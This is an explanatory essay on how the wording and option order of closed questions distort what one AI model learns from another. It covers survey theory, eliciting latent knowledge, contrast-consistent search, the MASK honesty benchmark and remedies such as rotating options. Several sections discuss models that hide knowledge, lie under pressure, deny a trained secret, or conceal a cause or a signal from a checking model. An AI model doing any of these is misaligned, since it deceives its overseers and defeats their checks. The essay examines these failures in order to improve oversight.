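Base rates also limit how informative such answers are. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 100 of 10,000 tasks, admits it half the time, and wrongly confesses in 2% of the other tasks. It will confess 248 times, and 50 of those confessions (20%) will be true. A "no" lowers the chance that it broke a rule from 1% to only about 0.5%.

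## Can fixed questions bring out what a model knows but does not say?

A model that has read the logs may not have drawn any conclusion about why the payment batch failed until someone asks. In that case the question helps determine the model's view, and there is no undistorted answer to recover. The small model excludes this case by assuming that the answering model already has a view, which a badly framed question can only distort. Survey researchers have long argued about whether the same thing happens in people.

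### Do people report opinions or put them together?

When interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions in January and June 1980, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance alone. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes two earlier explanations for this instability. Converse thought that many people had no real opinion and chose an answer almost at random. His critics replied that people do have stable "true attitudes", but that vague questions add error to their answers.

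Zaller and Feldman rejected both explanations. They argued that most people hold reasons, which they called considerations, for favouring each side of most issues. A question brings some of these to mind, especially recent ones, and the person averages them to answer. Suppose 80% of a woman's considerations favour more public spending. If she answers from one drawn at random, she will support more spending 80% of the time, but her answers on two occasions will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If she averages three, she will support it 90% of the time and her answers will match 81% of the time.

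A true attitude plus random error would also produce answers that fluctuate a lot around a steady leaning, so repeated answers can't show which explanation is right. Zaller and Feldman therefore examined what people had in mind when they answered. In 1987, interviewers asked 457 people about three policies, including government job guarantees, and asked 360 of them again a month later. Half the sample discussed each question before answering it, and the other half explained their answers afterwards.

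In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) reported that about two thirds of the people who discussed the question before answering it gave reasons on both sides over the two interviews. One teacher demanded more government spending in May, citing a crisis in education. In June he wanted cuts because he thought government was too big, and he did not mention schools.

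In the group that explained their answers afterwards, people whose reasons all favored the same side gave the same answer in both interviews 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the policy. People whose reasons were evenly split did so 50% to 59% of the time, although there were only 7 to 11 of them per policy. These results fit the theory, but people can also make up reasons for an answer they have just given. The theory also predicted that thinking about a question first would bring more considerations to mind and so make answers steadier. Answers were not steadier, perhaps because the two halves of the sample had different chances to give no opinion.

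The theory probably fits some opinions better than others. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) found that new question frames changed the pattern of support on two of four issues. He later acknowledged that a fuller version of the theory overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

### How could we tell in a model?

A researcher can look for a stored answer in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. If the model had already concluded that the certificate was the cause, some internal signal of that conclusion should stay the same when the question is reworded, even if the model's pick changes. The conclusion should also affect other tasks, so that a model allowed to repair the system, for example, would renew the certificate whatever it had picked from the list. If the model instead forms its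 answer only when asked, the internal signal should change with the wording, especially when the logs contain evidence for several causes.

Both accounts can be true of the same model. It may already have the certificate's expiry date stored but form an explanation of what stopped the payments only when someone asks.

Consistent choices don't prove that a model had stored an answer. Huang found that models with a firm stance answered nearly the same way under both wordings, but a model could also form such a stance anew each time from considerations that all favor the same answer. Distinguishing the two requires finding the internal signal, which researchers have been trying to do for another reason.

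### The truth, or what people would believe?

Latent knowledge is information that a model has but does not state when asked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. To predict that video correctly, the system has to represent the theft somewhere in its computation, so it has information that the people watching lack.

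A possible remedy is to train a "reporter" that reads the system's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" But people can supply training answers only for cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would get all of those cases right. A direct translator reports what the system has represented, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in training, so training does not favour the direct translator. If people mislabel even a few cases, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

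Christiano and colleagues then consider letting a person plan the thefts and label them, since the planner knows things an observer would miss. But a reporter could still match those labels by predicting what a very careful observer would conclude after checking for every trick people can think of, and it would go wrong on a trick that no person could think of. The argument shows that this failure is possible, but not how often training would produce it.

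A fixed list can hide the difference even in cases where the two reporters disagree. Suppose that people reading the payment logs would blame the network whenever connections fail:

| Actual cause | Options | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network fault | Lock, network, bad input | Network | Network |
| Expired certificate | Lock, network, bad input | Network, as the closest option | Network |
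| Expired certificate | Lock, network, bad input, certificate | Certificate | Network |

In the second row, the direct translator has recognised the certificate problem and the human simulator has not taken it into account, but both pick "network fault". An open question would separate them, and so would a list that included the certificate problem. But the small model can add that option only if it has already identified the certificate as a possible cause.

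Short lists do make it harder for a model to cheat. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that drew 197 proposals for solving the problem. Some would reward a reporter when its answers help another AI system with a task, on the theory that true answers are more useful than a person's mistaken beliefs. A reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words, so several proposals allowed only a few possible answers. It could still encode information in its answers to questions that people cannot check.

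### Looking for truth without asking

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid relying on either people's answers or the model's own. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a pattern in the activations that behaves as truth should. It has five steps:

1. Write out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
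2. Run both versions through the model and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" recording from every "Yes" recording, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the last word alone.
4. Use a linear probe to turn each recording into a probability that the statement is true. Call it y for the "Yes" version and n for the "No" version.
5. Adjust the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions.

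Loss = [y − (1 − n)]² + [min(y, n)]²

The first term measures consistency. "Yes" and "No" can't both be right, so y and n should add up to one. A probe could satisfy this by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller of the two numbers toward zero.

| y | n | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
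| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The method answers a question by averaging y and 1 − n. The answer is yes if the average is above 0.5. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a text other than truth would satisfy both terms.

The first two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the loss doesn't show which end of the scale means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate, which requires knowing some correct answers. They also describe a way to choose the reading that, in principle, doesn't require any.

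"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested its method on ten sets of questions and six models. The averages exclude one model because it had trained on nine of the ten sets. The method's probe, trained without correct answers, was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, and correcting for any lean toward one answer, gave 67.2%, while a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. The method's accuracy also varied only about half as much between prompts as the accuracy of direct questions.

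The most relevant test for latent knowledge began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. Most models were unaffected. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, but the accuracy of the probe reading its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the information was still in the activations when the model's own answers got worse. Copying mistakes from a prompt is a mild form of misreporting, though, and a model that deliberately hides what it knows might behave differently.

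### Why truth is not the only thing that fits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. For example, a probe could give y = 1 and n = 0 for every question about a payment log written on a Tuesday, and y = 0 and n = 1 for every other question. The two numbers always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, even though the probe only detects whether the log was written on a Tuesday. A low loss by itself is therefore not evidence that a probe has found truth.

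The proof does not show that training would actually find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes had learned to separate "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts perfectly.

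A more realistic version added an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. This resembles the human simulator, since the method recovered what someone believed instead of what was true. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may instead have detected only whether Alice's word ("positive" or "negative") matched the one at the end of the prompt.

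In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice answering questions about the topics of other texts, but didn't give her opinion on the text in question. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, nearly half of the probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

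Ordinary changes in wording also affected the results. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods did better with Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally than when it contained only "True or false?" The differences were less regular in other models. There is no principled way to choose the better prompt without already having the right answers. Reading the activations doesn't avoid framing effects, because the activations also depend on the prompt.

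Burns argued that only a few features would look like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model predicts internet text better if it represents what many people and groups believe. Each set of beliefs can be consistent, so more consistency rules may not single out the model's own.

### Have later methods done better?

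*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains part of the difficulty. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found a related limit with a different method. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked a model only which of two poems was better. The method could not recover the preference because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem corresponded to it.

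*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of such methods on two Llama models. Some methods used no correct answers, while others learned from correct answers to much easier questions. In one test, the methods had to identify correct solutions to mathematics problems. Adding a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense changed it by less than 2.

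In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning more than by truth.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no true or false answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and uncertain scores to the politics. Several methods ranked the correct solutions well above the incorrect ones, but all of them scored the political claims with about as much confidence as the mathematics. The confidence term in contrast-consistent search may contribute to this, because it works like a forced choice. In the loss table above, a probe that outputs 0.5 for "don't know" receives a penalty of 0.25 even when "don't know" is the right answer.

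Most methods also did poorly on rare events. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe sequences of computer commands, they ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one at most 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. The exception was a probe trained on easy comparisons of numbers, which reached 87% with the larger model but only 67% with the smaller one.

Combining several methods helped only partly. The tests excluded both methods that retrain the whole model and models that might deliberately interfere. Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures can go unnoticed, because people use such methods mainly when they have no correct answers to check against.

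### Taking agreement as a sign of belief

*The MASK Benchmark* uses a model's answers instead of its activations. It has over 1,500 examples, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). The model first answers a prompt that gives it a reason to lie, then answers three neutral questions about the same claim. A judge model decides what position each reply takes, and treats a remark such as "some people say" as no position.

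If the neutral answers conflict, *The MASK Benchmark* records that the model has no belief about the claim. If they agree and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the benchmark counts that answer as a lie. Asking three times therefore helps avoid counting an answer as a lie when the model's answers merely depend on the wording.

This protection is incomplete because a model that guesses evenly between yes and no will give three matching answers a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), and the benchmark will then count the guess as a belief. A model with a strong tendency to answer "yes" will give matching answers even more often if all three questions have the same polarity. In one of the six categories, the benchmark skips the neutral questions because the prompt itself supplies the relevant facts.

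### Questions that need the hidden fact

Researchers have also trained models to use a secret fact but deny knowing it. The secret was a word, an instruction or the user's gender. A second model then tried to work out the secret using various techniques. In two of the three cases, the best techniques made the first model continue a text instead of answering a question, for instance by writing the first words of its reply for it. In the third case, techniques that read the first model's activations did better.

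"Do you know the user's gender?" is a poor question for such a model, because the model was trained to answer "no". A closed question may still work if the model needs the hidden fact to choose an answer. For example, "Should this user wear a suit or a dress to the wedding?" lets the model pick either option without admitting that it knows the user's gender. The questioner would have to compare answers for different users, since a model that suggests a suit to everyone gives no evidence of what it knows. The questioner also has to suspect what the secret is about before it can write the question. In the experiments, the researchers had planted the secrets themselves and could check every guess.

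### When a model describes itself

Nobody can check a model's answers to questions about consciousness, and it is unclear whether the model has an answer to report. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked OLMo 2, an open model with about a billion parameters, several such questions 25 times each.

| Request | Claims consciousness or experiences | Denies them |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you conscious?" | 2 | 23 |
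| The same question, with a one-word answer and no hedging | 9 | 15 |
| An instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly | 19 | 6 |
| Whether a researcher is right that it has experiences | 0 | 22 |

The plain question produced denials in 23 of 25 cases (92%). Telling a model to ignore its guidelines suggests that they prevent it from saying something, so the claims in the third row are not very surprising. Asking for one word suggests nothing about consciousness, but it reduced the denials from 23 to 15. A difference that large between two sets of 25 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

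Šekrst traced the denials to the training texts. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a large text collection that closely resembles the model's early training data. It appears roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the much smaller set of example dialogues later used to turn the model into an assistant. The formatting that marks a text as a chat had a stronger effect than any rewording. Without it, the model mostly stopped describing itself as it had been trained to.

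Šekrst argues that a system's report is evidence of an inner state only if the report is about that system and depends on that state. By this standard, a trained denial of an inner state is no better evidence than a trained claim to have one. The results come from small models. Much larger ones might give steadier answers, but training could produce that steadiness, so it would not show that the answers depend on an inner state.

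### A lie or a framing effect?

Suppose the answering model altered a backup script while repairing the payment system. The small model asks, "Did you change anything outside the payment system?" and the answering model replies "no". The small model can't tell from this reply whether the answering model is hiding the change, leans toward answering "no", or counts the script as part of the payment system.

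Zaller and Feldman describe a similar puzzle from 1986. A *New York Times* poll found that 37% of Black Americans approved of President Reagan, but a *Washington Post* poll soon afterwards found only 23%. The *Post* had used Black interviewers, who told people the survey was about the attitudes of Black Americans. Some people may have hidden their approval to avoid embarrassment, or some may have been unsure and the introduction may have brought different reasons to mind. Zaller and Feldman note that the evidence fits either explanation.

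Changing one thing at a time can help distinguish a framing effect from a lie. If the meaning of a model's answer changes when "yes" and "no" swap meanings, the form of the question is at least part of the cause. If it changes only when the truth would get the model into trouble, dishonesty becomes a more likely explanation. But a prompt that gives a model a reason to lie also changes the wording and may suggest a character for it to play, so the pressure prompts in MASK can't fully separate lying from these other effects.

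Suppose the small model also asks, "Did you leave everything outside the payment system as it was?" and gets a "yes". This agrees with the earlier "no", so a simple tendency to answer "no" cannot explain both answers. But they would also agree if the questioned model was mistaken, had learned a standard reply, was predicting what the small model would believe, or was lying consistently. If honest and dishonest models both give matching answers 95% of the time, a match does not change the probability of dishonesty.

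Disagreement does not prove ignorance either. UnifiedQA gave worse answers after a misleading prompt, although a probe could still recover the correct ones from its activations. The small model would do better to compare the backup script with an earlier copy to find out whether the answering model changed it.

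## Which question designs reduce the distortion, and what do they cost?

The small model can usually improve its question even when it can't check the answer against a file. Distortions from option order, wording, missing options and forced choice each need a different fix, and most fixes require extra requests to the answering model.

### Asking in several orders

The simplest remedy for an order effect is to ask the same question with the options in different orders and combine the answers. Averaging over every possible order makes the result independent of order, but four options have 24 orders. Zheng and colleagues therefore used only four rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), so that each option took each position and letter once. On grade-school science questions, rotation lowered the standard deviation of recall by an average of 8.6 points across 20 models and raised accuracy by 5.7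 points, but it required asking each question four times. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly did not help.

A questioner that asks in both orders can average the probabilities or count votes. In the earlier example of a slot effect, the model picked the correct option 77% of the time when it came first and 40% when it came second. The average is 58%, so averaging selects the correct option. If the questioner sees only the most probable answer in each order, the vote is tied, but it still learns that the order decided the answer.

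Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, used the two-order version at OpenAI. A model compared two chatbot responses to the same request and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. It judged every pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time, and the researchers averaged the results.

The extra calls don't always improve accuracy much. Voting over several orders raised the accuracy of Laya, the small model that Khan and L tested, from 69.1% to 69.7% but took 4.1 times the computation. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) note that such voting takes a lot of computation and propose adapting the number of repetitions. Laya's answers changed mostly when its confidence was low, so a questioner could make fewer calls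 by repeating only the questions it answered with low confidence.

Changing the labels requires no extra model calls. *Your LLM Judge may be biased* reports that a version of Llama 2 nearly always chose B when sorting film reviews into "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", so it classified 100% of the positive reviews correctly but only 15% of the negative ones. With the labels P and N, it classified 75% of the positive reviews and 96% of the negative ones correctly. But finding the cause took several experiments, and another model might be biased towards P.

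### Subtracting the pull

Zheng and colleagues also developed a cheaper method, PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation"). It measures a model's pull toward each label on a few questions, then removes that pull from the answers to the rest:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in every rotation.
2. For each label, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every option has had every label once, so the content contributes equally to all the labels and any difference between them comes from the pull.
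3. Convert these averages into probabilities that add up to one, then average them over the sample. The result is the model's prior, its preference for each label regardless of content.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each label's probability by its prior, and rescale.

In the two-option example, the model gives A a probability of 77% when A labels the correct option and 60% when it labels the wrong one. Steps 2 and 3 give a prior of 69% for A and 31% for B. When the correct option comes first, dividing each probability by its prior gives 0.77/0.69 = 1.12 for A and 0.23/0.31 = 0.74 for B, which rescale to 60% and 40%. When the correct option comes second, the same calculation also gives it 60%, which is the probability based on content alone.

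With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe takes an average of 1.15 calls per question. It doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it does require the model's answer probabilities. These were not available for GPT-3.5-turbo, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them by sampling 100 answers. On the science questions, PriDe lowered the standard deviation of recall by 5.6 points, about two thirds as much as full rotation, but raised accuracy by only 1.3 points.

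PriDe also assumes that the pull is about the same for every question. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, found that this assumption can fail. They compared eight remedies on a model with 1.7 billion parameters that returns a probability for each option. For each remedy, they measured the accuracy drop, which is the average accuracy over many orders minus the share of questions the model got right in every order tested. PriDe increased the drop from 10.4 to 12.5 points. Most of the increase came from three small datasets, where the estimated prior was probably noisy. Liu and colleagues think this model's order effects depend mainly on the individual question. If so, no shared correction can remove them.

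### Models built to ignore order

The same comparison included designs that make order effects impossible. The figures below are averages over seven datasets covering exam questions, user requests to be sorted by purpose, and web tasks.

| Remedy | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 1× |
| PriDe | 67.9% | 12.5 | about 1× |
| Average over 2 random orders | 68.3% | 7.0 | 2× |
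| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8× |
| Shortlist the options, then rotate | 68.5% | 0 | 14–32× |
| Encode each option without the question | 60.5% | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8% | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 1× |

Tree attention removes the effect of option order by keeping the options separate until the final step, which scores them. The tokens of each option can draw on the question and on earlier tokens of the same option, but not on other options. Every option also gets the same position numbers, so the model has no information about which came first. Encoding the options without the question also removes the order effect, but it loses important details. On questions such as "which is NOT ...", accuracy fell from 68.0% to 44.4%.

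Random orders worked slightly better than rotations on questions with ten options. Eight random orders left an accuracy drop of 7.8 points and ten rotations left 8.7, perhaps because rotating a list keeps most options next to the same neighbours. Shorter lists also reduced the effect of option order. With options in the worst order, OpenAI's decision model kept 97.8% of its average accuracy on lists of 4 options but only 44.2% on lists of 151.

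Khan and L got a similar result by retraining Laya with a layout that processes the options in parallel, which reduced its flip rate from 25.8% to 0.5%. Retraining it in the ordinary layout reduced the flip rate to 11.4%, and shuffling the options in the same training examples brought it down to 7.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the examples themselves, which also raised accuracy from 69% to about 86% and so probably left the model undecided less often. Shuffling helped less in Liu and colleagues' study, where it reduced the accuracy drop by less than one point.

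The small model can't install tree attention in a model that another company runs. A zero flip rate also doesn't mean the answers are right. The version trained with tree attention got 32% of the questions wrong, regardless of the order.

### Stable answers can be stably wrong

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested how accuracy and stability change together. They gave four models 1,140 questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark, and 1,172 grade-school science questions. Each cell below gives MMLU accuracy, followed where applicable by the flip rate over the rotations.

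| Strategy | Calls | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a letter | 1 | 82%, 20% | 84%, 23% | 74%, 31% | 59%, 55% |
| Reason, then pick a letter | 1 | 89%, 13% | 87%, 21% | 75%, 34% | 66%, 53% |
| Vote over four rotations | 4 | 82% | 85% | 75% | 62% |
| Reason, then vote | 4 | 89% | 90% | 78% | 71% |
| Answer freely, then have the model match the answer to an option | 2 | 82%, 13% | 83%, 17% | 69%, 32% | 59%, 49% |
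| Answer freely, then have software match it by similarity | 1 | 47%, 0% | 45%, 0% | 41%, 0% | 37%, 0% |
| Rate each option separately | 4 | 83% | 86% | 68% | 56% |

Accuracy and stability often changed independently. When GPT-4.1 mini answered freely and then matched its answer to an option, its flip rate fell but it was no more accurate. Reasoning made Llama more accurate but hardly changed its flip rate, although the standard deviation of its recall fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points. Voting over rotations of the options without reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.8 points.

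Software matching is the extreme case of a stable but inaccurate method. It compares the wording of the free answer with each option, so the order of the options can't affect it, and it would score perfectly on a test of stability. But with GPT-4.1 mini, it gave the same wrong answer in every order on about 40% of the questions and found no match on another 14%.

When Hanna and Feng had a model match a free answer to the answer options, they kept the free answer fixed and rotated only the options, so every flip came from the matching step. Matching is itself a closed question, so option order can affect it. On the science questions, this strategy lowered Qwen's accuracy from 89% to 84% and raised its flip rate from 14% to 20%.

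Hanna and Feng tested small models with one set of prompts per strategy, so the ranking of strategies may differ for other models. Some of the flips may also be random variation.

### Asking in both polarities

For a yes-or-no question, the small model can ask about a claim and about its opposite. It might ask whether an expired certificate caused the failure and, in a separate conversation, whether something else did. Averaging the two answers' support for the certificate explanation cancels a tendency to agree with any suggested answer, if that tendency is equally strong for both questions.

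The answers should be letters, such as "A for correct, B for incorrect", because Huang found that "yes" and "no" can hide this tendency. Also swapping what the letters mean brings the total to four calls.

Removing a suggestion from the question can work better than balancing it. When Eloundou and colleagues told their judge which response went to which group, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often contradicted itself by doing the same when they swapped the groups. They reduced these false alarms by hiding the groups and asking the judge which response would stereotypically go to which group. Similarly, the small model can leave its own guess out of the question.

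### Drafting the list from open answers

Even if the small model asked about its three causes in all six orders and both polarities, the answers would not reveal the certificate, because it is not one of the options. The model needs to ask an open question first and build the list from the replies. The list is still useful after that because it lets the model compare the causes directly.

Hanna and Feng's strategies that begin with a free answer resemble this design, but their option lists already existed and always contained the correct answer. They therefore measured the drawbacks of an open first step, but not whether it recovers a missing option. Their matching prompt would also have hidden a missing option, because they told the model to choose the closest option if the free answer was imperfect. This could turn "expired certificate" back into "network fault".

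The software could leave an answer unmatched, and did so on 14% to 20% of the MMLU questions. This is a failure in an exam, where the right answer is always among the options, but for the small model it would be a useful sign that its list of options may be incomplete.

The new list should also offer "a cause not on this list" and "can't tell from the logs". These should be separate options because the small model should extend the list after the first answer and find more data after the second. The prompt should also say that the listed causes may all be wrong, because a sentence like this sharply reduced Gemini 3.0 Flash's wrong picks in Kim and Jung's test. The drawback is that the small model will lose a few correct answers to "can't tell".

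### Ratings instead of picks

Ratings can show how close the options were, which a forced choice hides. Hanna and Feng had the models rate each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the other options. Compared with having the models pick a letter, this raised MMLU accuracy by about 1 point for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but lowered it by 7 points for Qwen and 3 for Llama.

Two or more options tied for the top rating on 6% of the questions for Claude and 27% for Llama. Accuracy was 31% to 56% on tied questions and 64% to 97% on the rest, depending on the model and benchmark, so a tie is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. Rating options separately works less well when one option refers to the others. On questions with options such as "all of the above", it was 12 to 23 points less accurate than picking a letter. The small model would have the same problem with an option such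 as "more than one of these".

A rating scale is also a fixed list, and its order can affect which score a judge chooses. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) has judges choose a score from a written rubric, presents the scores in several balanced orders, and averages the results.

Huang's ratings of moral dilemmas were fairly consistent. A model's estimated stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across the 24 versions of the request, while the largest pull in the yes-or-no answers was 0.91. That consistency took many calls, and a single rating may be less reliable.

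### Letting the model answer freely

Huang also removed the answer options. The models read a dilemma and two possible actions, then wrote in their own words what they would do. Separate judge models classified each reply as choosing one action, choosing the other, or not clearly committing to either.

Judges from two model families classified 97.5% of 23,035 replies from 21 model configurations as committing to a course of action. The two families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether a reply committed to any course, not which one. Changing the order or labels of the judges' options, or repeating the request, did not reverse any committed verdict.

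The stance in the free text also matched the ratings well, with a correlation across dilemmas of 0.87 for the median configuration. Its correlation with the balanced yes-or-no answers was the same. These figures measure only agreement between methods, because the dilemmas have no agreed solutions to check the answers against.

Huang's judges were much more stable than Hanna and Feng's matching step, although both answered a closed question about a free reply. One likely reason is that Huang's models had seen both courses before writing, so their replies usually fitted one of them. The judges could also report that a reply fitted neither, and Huang recommends passing those replies to a person instead of forcing a label.

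Free text has other drawbacks. A 50-token reply can carry up to 830 bits at Rinberg and colleagues' ceiling of 16.6 bits per token. Something also has to read the reply, which takes at least one more call if a model does it. A strategic answering model can use the reply to argue for the cause it prefers, mention only the evidence for that cause, or hide a signal in its wording.

A separate model can read the written answer, classify it, and pass only a label to the small model. The small model still receives only a bit or two of information, as it would with fixed options, and the classifier is exposed to the argument in the answer. The small model also doesn't see the explanation, which might have revealed that its list of options was wrong.

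### The payment question, redesigned

A better version of the small model's original question combines the remedies, with each call in a separate conversation:

| Step | Question | Calls | Most that the answers can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the causes | "What could have caused this failure?", answered in at most 30 tokens | 2 | 996 bits |
| Compare them | Which of six options is the most likely explanation?, in six orders | 6 | 15.5 bits |
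| Check the leading one | Is it correct, incorrect or impossible to tell?, in both polarities and with the letters for "correct" and "incorrect" swapped | 4 | 6.3 bits |
| Total | | 12 | about 1,018 bits |
| Original question | Which of three options is the cause? | 1 | 1.6 bits |

The six options are the three original causes, the expired certificate from the open answers, "a cause not on this list" and "can't tell from the logs". The question is asked six times, so that each option appears once in each position, with that position's letter. The six picks can carry 15.5 bits in total, but identifying one of six options takes at most 2.6. The other bits mostly show how much the order matters.

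In the earlier example, the answering model gives the certificate 60% and a database lock 20%. When the certificate isn't an option, the lock leads the network fault by 50% to 30%, a gap of only 0.5 in log-odds. A slot effect of 0.8 can reverse that, so the answer to the original question is "database lock" or "network fault" depending on which comes first. When the certificate is listed, it leads the lock by 1.1 in log-odds, which the same slot effect can't reverse, so all six orders give the certificate.

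Most of the gain in this case comes from the open question. The small model could therefore ask the two open questions, compare the causes in two opposite orders, and continue only if the picks differ. That takes four calls when the picks agree. The full version makes the answering model read the logs twelve times. If the logs are 5,000 tokens long, that is 60,000 tokens instead of the 5,000 needed to read them once.

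Several errors can remain after all twelve calls. When the small model drafts the list, it may put "expired certificate" under "network fault" and lose the distinction. The answering model is asked for a single cause in every version, so a failure that needed two faults together may appear to have only one cause. An answering model that is trying to hide the real cause can leave it out of both open answers and then pick the same wrong option every time.

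The hardest error to catch occurs when neither model has identified the real cause. Suppose the certificate did expire, but the payments failed because the bank had blocked the company's account that evening, and the logs don't record the block. The answering model mentions the certificate in both open answers, picks it in all six orders and confirms it in both polarities. Offering "A cause not on this list" doesn't help, because nothing in the logs points to another cause. More orders and wordings would produce the same answer. The small model would discover the mistake only when the payments still failed after it renewed the certificate and reran the batch.
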